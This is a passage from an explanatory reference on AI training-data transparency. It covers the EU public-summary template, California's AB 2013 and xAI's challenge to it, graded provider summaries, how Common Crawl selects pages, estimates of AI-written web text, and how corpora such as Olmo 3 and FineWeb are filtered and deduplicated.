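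The provider must also rank all the domains it scraped (site names such as "example.com") by how much content it took from each, and list the top 10 percent. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large company and a small one had each scraped a million domains, the large one would list 100,000 and the small one 1,000.

The list ranks sites by size, so a small blog will probably not appear, even if the developer scraped every post. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but this is voluntary. The listing requirement also doesn't apply to pages that a developer gets from Common Crawl, because those count as a public dataset. A developer that took all its web text from there would have no domains to list.

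The three remaining sections are short:

- User data: whether the provider trained on people's interactions with its AI models or with its other services, and which services those were.
- Synthetic data: which AI models produced it. A provider doesn't have to report here that it used a model to clean or label data.
- Other sources: anything left over, such as books that the provider scanned itself, or answers written by paid workers.

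The last part covers **data processing**. EU copyright law lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining, and providers must describe what they did to respect such opt-outs. They must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. But the Commission states that this doesn't include "data selection practices" meant to make the model more capable.

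The Commission's template leaves out most of what this reference calls curation. A developer can use a classifier to discard nearly everything it collected and complete the template without mentioning the classifier. The Commission omitted this deliberately, since it lists the precise way providers curate their data among the things it wants to keep confidential. It also decided not to require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources.

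The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly and demand corrections. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office will not go through the corpus work by work or check whether the provider trained on a particular text.

The table sets both laws against the eight questions from the previous section:

| Question | EU public summary | AB 2013 |
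|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Nothing | How the datasets further the system's purpose |
| 2. Sources | Large public datasets, the biggest crawled domains, descriptions of the rest | Sources or owners |
| 3. Rules for keeping documents | Removal of illegal content; general approach to using part of a large public dataset | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data |
| 4. Whether more data helped | A size band only | A number or range only |
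| 5. What is missing | Languages, and some other characteristics | General types of data only |
| 6. Lost context | Nothing | Nothing specific |
| 7. Consent | Opt-outs, licences, use of user data | Copyright status, licences, personal information |
| 8. Access to the corpus | Links to large public datasets | Nothing |

AB 2013 is far shorter than the European form, but it covers the purpose and cleaning of the data, the main things that form leaves out. However, a developer may be able to comply with a single sentence.

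### Grading the summaries

The most systematic check on these documents comes from researchers rather than a regulator. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the EU template into 242 metrics, each covering one piece of information, such as the provider's name or its contact details. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study.

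Every metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a score for transparency, while accessibility and comprehension make up a score for usefulness, meaning whether people could act on the information. An evaluator gives each metric 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. Metrics also have weights, so that a key question about sources counts for more than a minor detail. The score as a share of the maximum is

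$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the mark for metric $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Both sums leave out metrics that don't apply to the model. The researchers then combine the results across dimensions and sections, and convert the totals to letters.

Researchers searched for public summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They also graded a "data summary" that Microsoft had posted with its small model Phi-4, because it resembled the template for public summaries, although Microsoft hadn't labelled it as one.

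| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

SpeakLeash, a Polish project, lost marks because it referred readers to outside papers instead of describing its public datasets. Microsoft left out whole sections. It answered a yes-or-no question in the template about data collection by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft first released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it has until August 2027 to publish a summary, and its low grade isn't evidence of a breach.

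The grades leave out metrics that don't apply, which is reasonable, since a developer that doesn't use synthetic data shouldn't lose marks for not describing it. But this also lets a developer get a high grade while giving very little information. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, about which the Commission requires almost nothing, and got an A for usefulness. Similarly, a developer that answers "no" to both questions about user data has nothing more to fill in for that section, where all four labelled summaries got 100 percent for transparency.

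The totals also don't match the published method. Blankvoort and colleagues say the overall score is the average of the section scores, which would give Bielik about 83 percent for usefulness and SmolLM3 about 70. But they report 71 and 86, which reverses the order. They may have pooled all the metrics by weight, so that a section with many important metrics counts for more than a short one. The section on crawled data is one of these, and Bielik scored only 51 percent for usefulness there. Either method is defensible, but a difference of one letter grade between two models may depend on which they used.

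The most important limitation is that the evaluators grade the document, not the data. They define "correctness", one of their dimensions, partly as accuracy, but with a closed model they have nothing to compare an answer with. In practice they can catch errors of form. Hugging Face lost marks for correctness for putting information about synthetic data in the wrong field. A company that falsely claimed to have respected every opt-out could score well if it wrote the claim clearly and in the right place.

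One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. This method is weaker than having two people score each summary separately. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the weights without consulting artists, publishers or others who might use the summaries.

### From four summaries to eighty

Enforcement seems to have prompted providers to publish more summaries. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 were missing. By early December, the running table in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded, and 46 models without one. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider for which the lab could find a summary, but the lab has since added ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent to the table.

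Both figures are imperfect measures of compliance. Microsoft published 12 of the 16 summaries still awaiting a grade, many of them for small, older models, so the rise to 80 partly reflects one company catching up.

The number of missing summaries depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL conceded that this might be lawful if one model was based on the other, but said it would aim to treat such models as separate in future. Under the Commission's rules, one summary can cover several models if the content would be identical. Google, which accounts for 14 of the 46 models on AIAL's list, has published summaries for whole families of models. AIAL calls the list preliminary, and some of the 46 may not need their own summary.

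The grades for the running cases are far apart:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |

The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are typical of those their makers publish. The lab has graded six summaries from OpenAI and eight from Anthropic, and gave each a D+ for usefulness.

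In August, AIAL reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which release, so nobody could look up the pages. Others wrote that they "may" have taken some step, which leaves open whether they did. In the field on illegal content, xAI mentioned no measures against child sexual abuse material. A regulator could demand corrections to all of these answers without seeing any training data. The lab's page also cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

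The summaries can be hard to find. AIAL found some almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. AIAL's table now links to all 80, so it is the best place to start.

A Stanford-led team publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

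The fall from 58 to 40 may exaggerate how much companies changed, because the team had added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. That edition also predates AB 2013's first deadline and enforcement in the EU, so it can't show whether either law worked. Like AIAL's grades, the index measures what companies disclose, not whether the disclosures are true.

### The argument for secrecy and xAI's lawsuit

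Companies have a commercial reason to disclose little about their training data. Suppose a developer spends months on experiments and learns that one obscure archive makes its model much better at chemistry. A rival that saw the archive on a published list could obtain it and skip the experiments. According to Popular AI, Elon Musk's company xAI argues in court that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect.

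xAI sued California's attorney general over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. The next day it posted a short disclosure which, it said, revealed no trade secrets. It made three constitutional claims: that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused.

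The judge accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets were. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the company had to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from common knowledge in the field, but wrote mostly about the industry in general. It conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and didn't allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

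xAI could probably have described the secrets it wanted to protect more specifically without informing its rivals, because courts can let a party file such details under seal.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they tell people about a product they might use, so he applied a middle level of scrutiny. Under that test, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he writes that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. For example, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. Still, he found a "distinct possibility"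 that xAI would eventually win this claim, since evidence might show that high-level summaries don't help consumers much.

The vaguer a summary of training data is, the less it reveals to rivals, but the harder it is to argue that it benefits consumers. For example, a summary that lists only "public internet data" does not help a patient choose a model.

xAI also complained that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". The judge observed that the company used the first term with ease in its own complaint. The objection to "data point" seems stronger, at least for readers. One developer could count tokens and another could count documents, and their figures wouldn't be comparable.

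xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law's twelve topics aren't an exhaustive list, so the question has no obvious answer. As of 28 November the court hadn't ruled. Its decision will concern only the injunction, and the district court has paused the rest of the case until then. Meanwhile AB 2013 remains in force. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures and, as LawAI notes, haven't sued.

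California answers the trade secret argument by saying that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which filed a brief in the appeal, makes a broader argument. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its page on the case, says that large technology companies control information about how their systems work and affect public debate, and that disclosure laws let people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens".

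Apertus and Olmo 3 show that developers can publish a whole training corpus, but they are weak evidence against xAI's argument for secrecy. Public institutions built Apertus and a non-profit institute built Olmo 3, so neither developer depends on keeping customers from a rival with similar data. The argument is also stronger for mixing shares and quality filters, which result from expensive experiments, than for the names of scraped sites. Knowing whether a company scraped a particular newspaper is much more useful to the newspaper than to a competitor, who can crawl the same site anyway. The European template roughly follows this distinction.

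A developer with a good reason to keep its data from competitors could still let an auditor inspect it in confidence and report only whether the public summary is accurate. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU template provides for such audits, but courts sometimes allow something similar. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines the company provided. That kind of access requires a lawsuit, and the public learns little about the findings.

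### Searching an open corpus

An open corpus is one that outsiders can download or search, and it usually comes with the code that built it. To find out whether it contains a certain text, such as the benchmark problem about Jerica and Louis, a reader can search the corpus instead of testing whether a model can complete the text.

An ordinary search, which reads the text from beginning to end, would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a suffix array instead. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list. The program opens the list in the middle, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and discards the other half. Each comparison halves what remains, so the number it needs for a corpus of $N$ tokens is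 about

$$\log_2 N$$

For 15 trillion tokens, that is only 44. The program can find the last occurrence in the same way, and the distance between the two gives the count.

Other tools are better suited to broad questions. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al., 2023) examined ten corpora and found that about half of the documents were duplicates in RedPajama, which reproduces the kind of text used to train early Llama models. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, starts with an Olmo model's answer. It marks the passages that also appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

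An exact search with these tools misses paraphrases, translations and different spellings, so an empty result doesn't prove that a subject is absent. A match also doesn't prove much about whether a document influenced the model, because the model might have produced a common phrase without it. Users also need to know which stages of training the index covers, since a text missing from the pretraining data may appear in later examples. Even so, a sceptic can check an answer by repeating the search.

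### The sixth provocation today

boyd and Crawford divided researchers into the Big Data rich and the Big Data poor. Access to training corpora has more levels than that. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the public gets a summary and cannot search the corpus. For Apertus, anyone can download all of it. This much of question 8 is checkable for all three models, since it only takes a visit to the developers' pages. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic has shown its corpus privately to anyone, such as a regulator, is unanswered.

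People who are allowed to download a corpus may still lack the means to use it. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up 60 terabytes, which would take more than five days to download on a gigabit connection. The index for *Infini-gram* takes about seven bytes per token, so an index of that corpus would take up about 105 terabytes. A university department can afford this, but most people who wonder whether their own writing is in the data cannot, so they depend on someone else to run a search tool and keep it online.

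Some questions can't be settled by searching at all. To learn how a filter changed a model, a researcher has to train one model with the filter and another without it. A common estimate of the number of operations needed for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this comes to about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$. A single GPU that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 500 years. This supports the view of Klein and colleagues that computing power is now scarcer than data.

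Small experiments are feasible, however. By the same estimate, that GPU could train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in three and a half days. A student could train and compare two such models in a week, using an open corpus with a filter for one and without it for the other. The result might not hold for a large model. The Olmo 3 team's small experiments had the same limitation, but that team, unlike the student, could go on to train a large model.

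## Where the data came from

The EU public summaries cover sources in more detail than anything else. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Swiss developers of Apertus filled in the same form, so a reader can compare their answers field by field.

### Three summaries side by side

The table shows OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's answers for Claude Opus 5, and the answers for Apertus 1.5 given in the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

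| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | 18 datasets, each with a link |
| Commercially licensed data | Neither yes nor no | Yes | No |
| Other private datasets | Yes, unnamed | Yes, unnamed | No |
| Crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Yes, unnamed |
| Period of crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | No answer |
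| Crawled domains | Categories of site | Categories of site | No answer |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | From unnamed models | Yes, no details |
| Other sources | Material written by professionals and vendors | "Acquired physical texts" | None |

All three corpora contain pages from Common Crawl, but neither company names the releases it used. Common Crawl publishes a new release roughly every month, and its own statistics show very little overlap in content between releases. Those statistics overstate the turnover because they count a page as new if a single character has changed. Even so, a corpus built from one release would differ a lot from one built from the 104 releases used for Olmo 3.

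The summaries also don't give the share of each source. A developer that took 5 percent of its text from Common Crawl and one that took 90 percent could give the same answers on the form. The only indication of a dataset's share is that providers must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type.

Under that rule, OpenAI's answer may be incomplete. The company used public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but it names only Common Crawl, for text. The list could still be complete if no public image dataset exceeded 3 percent of the public images, but OpenAI would then have had to combine at least 34 image datasets, and at least 34 each for audio and video.

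Both companies describe kinds of sites in the form's space for the most relevant domains. OpenAI mentions technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-hosting services, "community and general-interest sites" and regional portals. Someone who runs a beekeeping forum can't tell from this whether GPTBot copied it. Anthropic lists technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites. It adds that some addresses end in .com, .org and .net, which is true of almost any collection of web pages. The AI Accountability Lab scored this part of Anthropic's summary at 24 percent for usefulness in its evaluation, *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

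The March 2013 date is odd because it is more than two years before OpenAI existed, so GPTBot can't have fetched the earliest pages. OpenAI may have included older collections crawled by others, such as Common Crawl's, though those belong under public datasets. The date also doesn't match OpenAI's Californian disclosure, in which the company says it began collecting data around 2018.

The form has yes and no boxes for commercial licences. OpenAI ticked a third box, "Other", which doesn't appear in the other two summaries. OpenAI explains that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, access to private archives, or both. It has announced deals with publishers such as Axel Springer and News Corp, but a reader can't tell whether these publishers' archives were used to train GPT-6 Astra.

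OpenAI names three of the models that produced its synthetic data, while Anthropic mentions only types, such as language models and speech-to-text models. But readers still learn little about where OpenAI's synthetic data originally came from, because text from GPT-5.6 depends on that model's own training data, which OpenAI describes in similarly general terms.

### What the Apertus summary adds

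The Swiss National AI Institute describes six large datasets each for text, audio and images. For example, VoxPopuli holds recordings of the European Parliament, while GigaSpeech holds about 10,000 hours of English from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube. The institute also links to a full list that includes the smaller datasets. It used no licensed or private data. This is consistent with slides by Schlag (2026), which describe a corpus made only from fixed versions of public data, mainly from Common Crawl.

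The summary isn't complete, however. The institute ticked "yes" for crawlers but gave no name, dates or sites. It may have meant the crawlers behind the public datasets, since the AI Accountability Lab treated most of this section as not applicable when it graded the first version of Apertus. The answer on synthetic data gives just as little detail. As of July 2026, the institute had not released the code that prepared the text for version 1.5, though it had promised to do so and had published the earlier version's code.

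A list of dataset names can also be hard to use, because a name like "dclm-edu" means nothing to most writers who wonder whether their work is in the corpus. AIAL's *Apertus* (2026) gave the first version full marks for public data sources but suggested that the developers describe the contents in plain categories, such as educational web pages and code.

Several of the main text datasets, including FineWeb-2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, are filtered versions of Common Crawl. To find out where their pages came from, a reader needs to know how Common Crawl picks pages.

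### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2008. It offers researchers "a copy of the Internet" in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but further down it accurately calls the dataset "a sample of the web".

The most detailed account of the process is in slides by one of its engineers, Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*. He also explained how the crawler scores pages when he replied to a language model researcher, Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The main steps at that time were:

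1. A program maps the links between domains in three recent monthly crawls and ranks each domain by its position in the network.
2. The crawler gathers candidate addresses. About 4 billion come from links in the previous crawl, another 4 billion from sitemaps (lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers), and 1.5 billion from a quick side crawl that starts at 40 million home pages.
3. Each domain gets a quota according to its rank. In 2022 this ranged from 35 million addresses for the top domains to 1,000 for the lowest.
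4. Every address gets a score. The score rises with each day since the crawler last fetched the page. It falls with each day since the crawler last saw a link to the page, and if the page was missing on the previous visit.
5. The program discards addresses below a minimum score, then takes the highest-scoring ones from each site until it reaches the site's limit.
6. Over about two weeks, the crawler requests these pages and stores what it receives.

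The ranking in the first step relies on harmonic centrality. For a domain $v$, this is

$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between $v$ and another domain $u$. A domain that is one link away from 10 others and two links away from 100 others scores $10 + 50 = 60$. The crawler also uses PageRank, which scores a domain by how many domains link to it and how important those are. As Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* explains, spammers can raise a site's PageRank by creating many pages that link to it, and harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate.

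In early 2023 the crawler requested about 4 billion pages in each crawl and received 3 billion. The others were missing, excluded by a robots.txt rule, or unreachable because of network errors. It cut off any page after one megabyte, and it doesn't store images.

Courtesy to website owners sets another limit, because the crawler waited at least five seconds between requests to the same host. At that pace, it would need more than 400 days to fetch the roughly seven million articles of English Wikipedia. (Developers who want all of Wikipedia can download it from Wikipedia itself.)

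Nagel also gives reasons why English may be overrepresented. The crawler's requests listed English as the preferred language and came from a data centre in Virginia, so a multilingual site might have sent its English version. Pages from nearby servers also arrived faster.

People sometimes try to correct such imbalances. Burchell describes how ten native speakers and a language model labelled a donated list of Arabic domains, which was then turned into starting points for future crawls. Because the donors had extracted the list from 80 earlier Common Crawl archives, it could help the crawler go deeper into Arabic sites it had already visited, but not find sites it had always missed.

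### A sample of what?

Common Crawl's August 2026 release contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Common Crawl reports on its blog that its map of links for June to August has 119.7 million domains, so the August release includes pages from fewer than three in ten of those domains. Many of the rest may be spam or no longer exist.

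Nobody can say what percentage of the web Common Crawl contains. When Allison (2025) asked its mailing list in *CC as % of the web?*, Henry Thompson answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because the open web has no upper bound. An online calendar with a "next month" button, for example, can produce new pages forever. It is more useful to ask whether the crawl has the pages that matter, but somebody has to decide which ones do. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, another thread on the list, a participant writes that Nagel's method "involves making some choices" and wishes somebody would measure them independently.

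Stefan Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), the best-known outside study of Common Crawl, draws on interviews with its staff. Baack's related work for Mozilla found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had been trained on filtered versions of the archive. According to metehanai's *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, one of Common Crawl's engineers told Mozilla it is "absolutely not true" that the archive holds the entire web.

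Like researchers who used Twitter's gardenhose in 2012, developers who use Common Crawl now work with a very large collection that somebody else selected. The developers know more about the selection, because Common Crawl publishes its rankings and much of its code. But the database of candidate addresses isn't public, as Nagel told Stegrell (*Mixture of questions*, 2023). Outsiders can see which pages the crawler fetched, but not all the pages it could have chosen, so they can't work out how likely any given page was to be included.

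A developer can't compare a sample of the web with the whole, because no complete collection of the web exists. Twitter could have made that comparison for its sample of tweets, because it held nearly all the public ones.

### Tracing a single page

Anyone can look up a page in Common Crawl's index, which has one row for every page in a release, with the page's address, its language and a pointer to the stored copy. davanstrien's *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* shows how to search the index from a laptop without downloading the archive. The stored copy comes with a record of where and when the crawler got it. In an example from Nagel's slides, the record for a page on a research wiki shows that the crawler fetched it on 9 December 2022 and the site had last changed it in January 2021. The record also gives the server's address and a fingerprint of the content.

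Checking whether Common Crawl holds a page usually takes more than one search. The crawler gradually reduces its visits to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026), so a page missing from the latest release may be in an older one. A website owner described in Search Engine Journal found 42 of his site's 97 pages in the July crawl. One article was in only one of the last twelve releases, and a search for its exact original address would have missed it because the crawler had found it through a newsletter link with tracking codes on the end.

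For Apertus, a reader can also trace a page from the archive to the corpus. FineWeb-2 keeps each document's address and the name of the crawl it came from, so the reader can search for the page to see whether it passed that dataset's filters. The Apertus developers then filtered the data again, so the reader would have to check their version too.

The address may still not lead to the author. If a news site copied a blogger's post and the program that removes duplicates kept the news site's version, the blogger's words would be in the corpus under the news site's address. Searching for a distinctive sentence from the post is more reliable than searching by address.

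For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, we can trace possible training data only as far as Common Crawl. If a page is in the archive, the companies could have used it, but that doesn't prove they did.

### Whose words does a crawl hold?

Even a complete list of websites would no longer show whether people wrote the text, because language models now generate some of the text on the web. To estimate how much, Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases dated from January 2019 to August 2026 (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). They divided domains into six tiers by PageRank and sampled each tier separately to get enough pages from the few very prominent sites. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

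The team used programs that detect AI-generated text, but these make mistakes in both directions. To measure false alarms, it ran them on pages from before 2022, when models wrote very little of the web. To measure misses, it used collections of text that researchers knew to be AI-generated. With a single detector, the correction would be

$$\theta = \frac{f - a}{s - a}$$

where $\theta$ is the true share of AI pages, $f$ the share that the detector flags, $s$ the share of AI pages that it catches and $a$ the share of human pages that it wrongly flags. Suppose that it catches 72 percent of AI pages, wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones and flags 21 percent of all pages. The true share is then $0.16 / 0.67$, or about 24 percent. The team's actual model combines two detectors and lets their error rates vary with features such as the language of a page.

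| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Most prominent tier of domains | 11.6% |
| Least prominent tier | 27.5% |

The share was close to zero before 2022, and since January 2025 it has risen by about 8 percentage points a year. Nearly four-fifths of the increase came from the two lowest tiers, which consist of sites such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

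Studies of new pages give higher figures. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis in which Graphite found that AI wrote nearly half of newly published English articles. A crawl also includes older pages, which lowers the share written by AI.

The comparison between languages is the least secure result. On the test collection for languages other than English, the main detector caught only 36 percent of AI-generated texts, which came from models from around 2023. The second detector worked only on pages with some English, and on actual web pages it did little better than chance. The main detector flagged 28.5 percent of pages from before 2022 that mix English with another language, so the estimate for such pages depends heavily on the correction. The team expects some of its simplifications to make the overall figure too low.

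The figures also don't distinguish between pages that a model wrote from scratch and pages that a person wrote and a model polished. boyd and Crawford complained that news reports treated Twitter accounts as people. It would be a similar mistake to assume that a person wrote every page in a crawl, or that a model alone wrote every page in this 24 percent.

The 24 percent figure doesn't directly apply to a training corpus. It is a share of pages, not tokens, and a developer that combines releases going back to 2013 will have a lower share before any filtering. The EU form doesn't give this share either, because its field for synthetic data covers only what a provider generated or had others generate for it. AI-written pages that a developer crawls count as ordinary web data.

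### What court records add about books

Judge William Alsup's order of June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that three authors brought over their books, helps explain Anthropic's phrase "acquired physical texts". According to the order, Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project in February 2024 and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". The company spent many millions of dollars on print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

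Before that, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It got almost 200,000 from a collection called Books3 in 2021, at least five million from the pirate site Library Genesis later that year, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022.

Anthropic kept the purchased and pirated books in a central library and selected subsets for training, so a book's presence there doesn't prove that Anthropic trained a model on it. The company made a working copy of each book it selected, removed text such as headers and page numbers, and converted the rest into tokens.

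The judge ruled that the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use under US copyright law, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files.

The settlement also produced a list of titles that authors can search, which no public summary offers. The list has far fewer than seven million titles because it leaves out duplicates and books that didn't meet certain conditions, such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. An author whose book isn't listed therefore can't conclude that Anthropic never had it.

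The judge's order is better evidence than Reddit's complaint about scraping, because the judge drew on Anthropic's internal documents and its employees' testimony. But the order came out more than a year before Claude Opus 5. Based on the order, the "physical texts" are probably books that Anthropic bought and scanned, though the company could have acquired them in some other way. The order doesn't show whether any text from the pirated copies remained in the corpus for Opus 5.

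### Grades for the sourcing question

| Part of the question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Stated | Stated in part | Checkable |
| Common Crawl releases | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable |
| Whether it used private data | Stated | Stated | Stated (none) |
| Suppliers of private data | Unanswered | Unanswered | Not applicable |
| Sites that its own crawler visited | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |
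| Models behind the synthetic data | Stated in part | Unanswered | Unanswered |
| Use of printed books | Unanswered | Stated; purchase and scanning inferred | Stated (none) |
| Share of each source | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable |
| AI-written text from the web | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |

Apertus is marked "stated" for private data because outsiders can inspect the datasets its developers published but can't prove that the developers used nothing else. To prove that, someone would have to retrain the model on the published data and get the same result.

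## How pages are filtered, and whether more data is better

boyd and Crawford called data cleaning subjective because researchers choose what to count and what to ignore. In Microsoft's *Exploring the Biases of Big Data*, Crawford makes the point more broadly: no data set is "untouched by human design". Developers of language models clean their data with programs, which apply the same rules to billions of pages. That is more consistent than a researcher tidying a spreadsheet, but people still choose the rules, and a small change to one of them can add or remove trillions of tokens.

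### What each step keeps

The table shows what share of Olmo 3's web documents survived each step, along with some of the choices involved:

| Step | Share kept | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and language detection | 15% | English only; limits on length, symbols and repetition |
| Removal of exact copies | 33% | A page with a thousand copies counts once |
| Removal of near-copies | 77% | How similar is too similar; the newest version stays |
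| Removal of repeated passages | 99% | Only passages of 500 bytes or more |
| Final mix | 33% | What counts as quality; how much of each topic to include |

These are shares of documents, which can differ a lot from shares of text. Removing repeated passages eliminated very few documents but cut 14 percent of the text. Only a third of the cleaned documents reached the final mix, but the mix has more than half as many tokens as the cleaned pool because the team repeated some documents.

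The last step involves the most judgement. One classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics, and another scored them for quality. Ettinger and colleagues divided each topic into 20 tiers by score, which made 480 groups, and decided how often to repeat each tier. In one example they give, the lowest 40 percent of documents are dropped and the top 5 percent are included seven times. In an earlier trial, they selected 250 billion tokens from a trillion and found that repeating the best 5 percent and filling the rest with single copies worked better than a simple cut-off that took the best quarter once. Each topic has its own settings, so a middling page about software may be included while a page with the same rank in another topic is not.

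About 35 percent of the 238 million academic PDFs reached the final mix, a much larger share than for web pages. The team also filtered PDFs by different rules, dropping files that were more than 30 percent tables or 20 percent numbers, which could easily exclude a statistical yearbook. It used two language models to look for personal information and identify the type of document. This allowed it to keep a conference paper that names its authors and their employers but remove a bank statement with the same details.

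Removing duplicates can go wrong, even though it sounds like the least subjective step. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they built FineWeb, a widely used English corpus, from 96 releases of Common Crawl. Basic filters left them with 36 trillion tokens. They then went through the releases from newest to oldest and removed every document that resembled one they had already kept. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them performed hardly better than models trained on the data before duplicates were removed.

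To find out why, the team looked at a 2013 release from which this method had removed 90 percent of the text. A model trained on the remaining 10 percent did worse than one trained on the removed text. The remaining text included more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages probably tend to stay online, so newer releases contain them too, and what appears only in an old release is often junk. The team switched to removing duplicates within each release separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better results.

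Penedo and colleagues also tested rules from C4, an older corpus. One rule drops every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. It raised scores on the HellaSwag benchmark more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed about 30 percent of all tokens. It would also delete many lists and a lot of poetry. The other C4 rules together did better and removed only about 7 percent, so the team used those instead. After the team added a few rules of its own, 15 trillion tokens remained.

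### Building a quality filter

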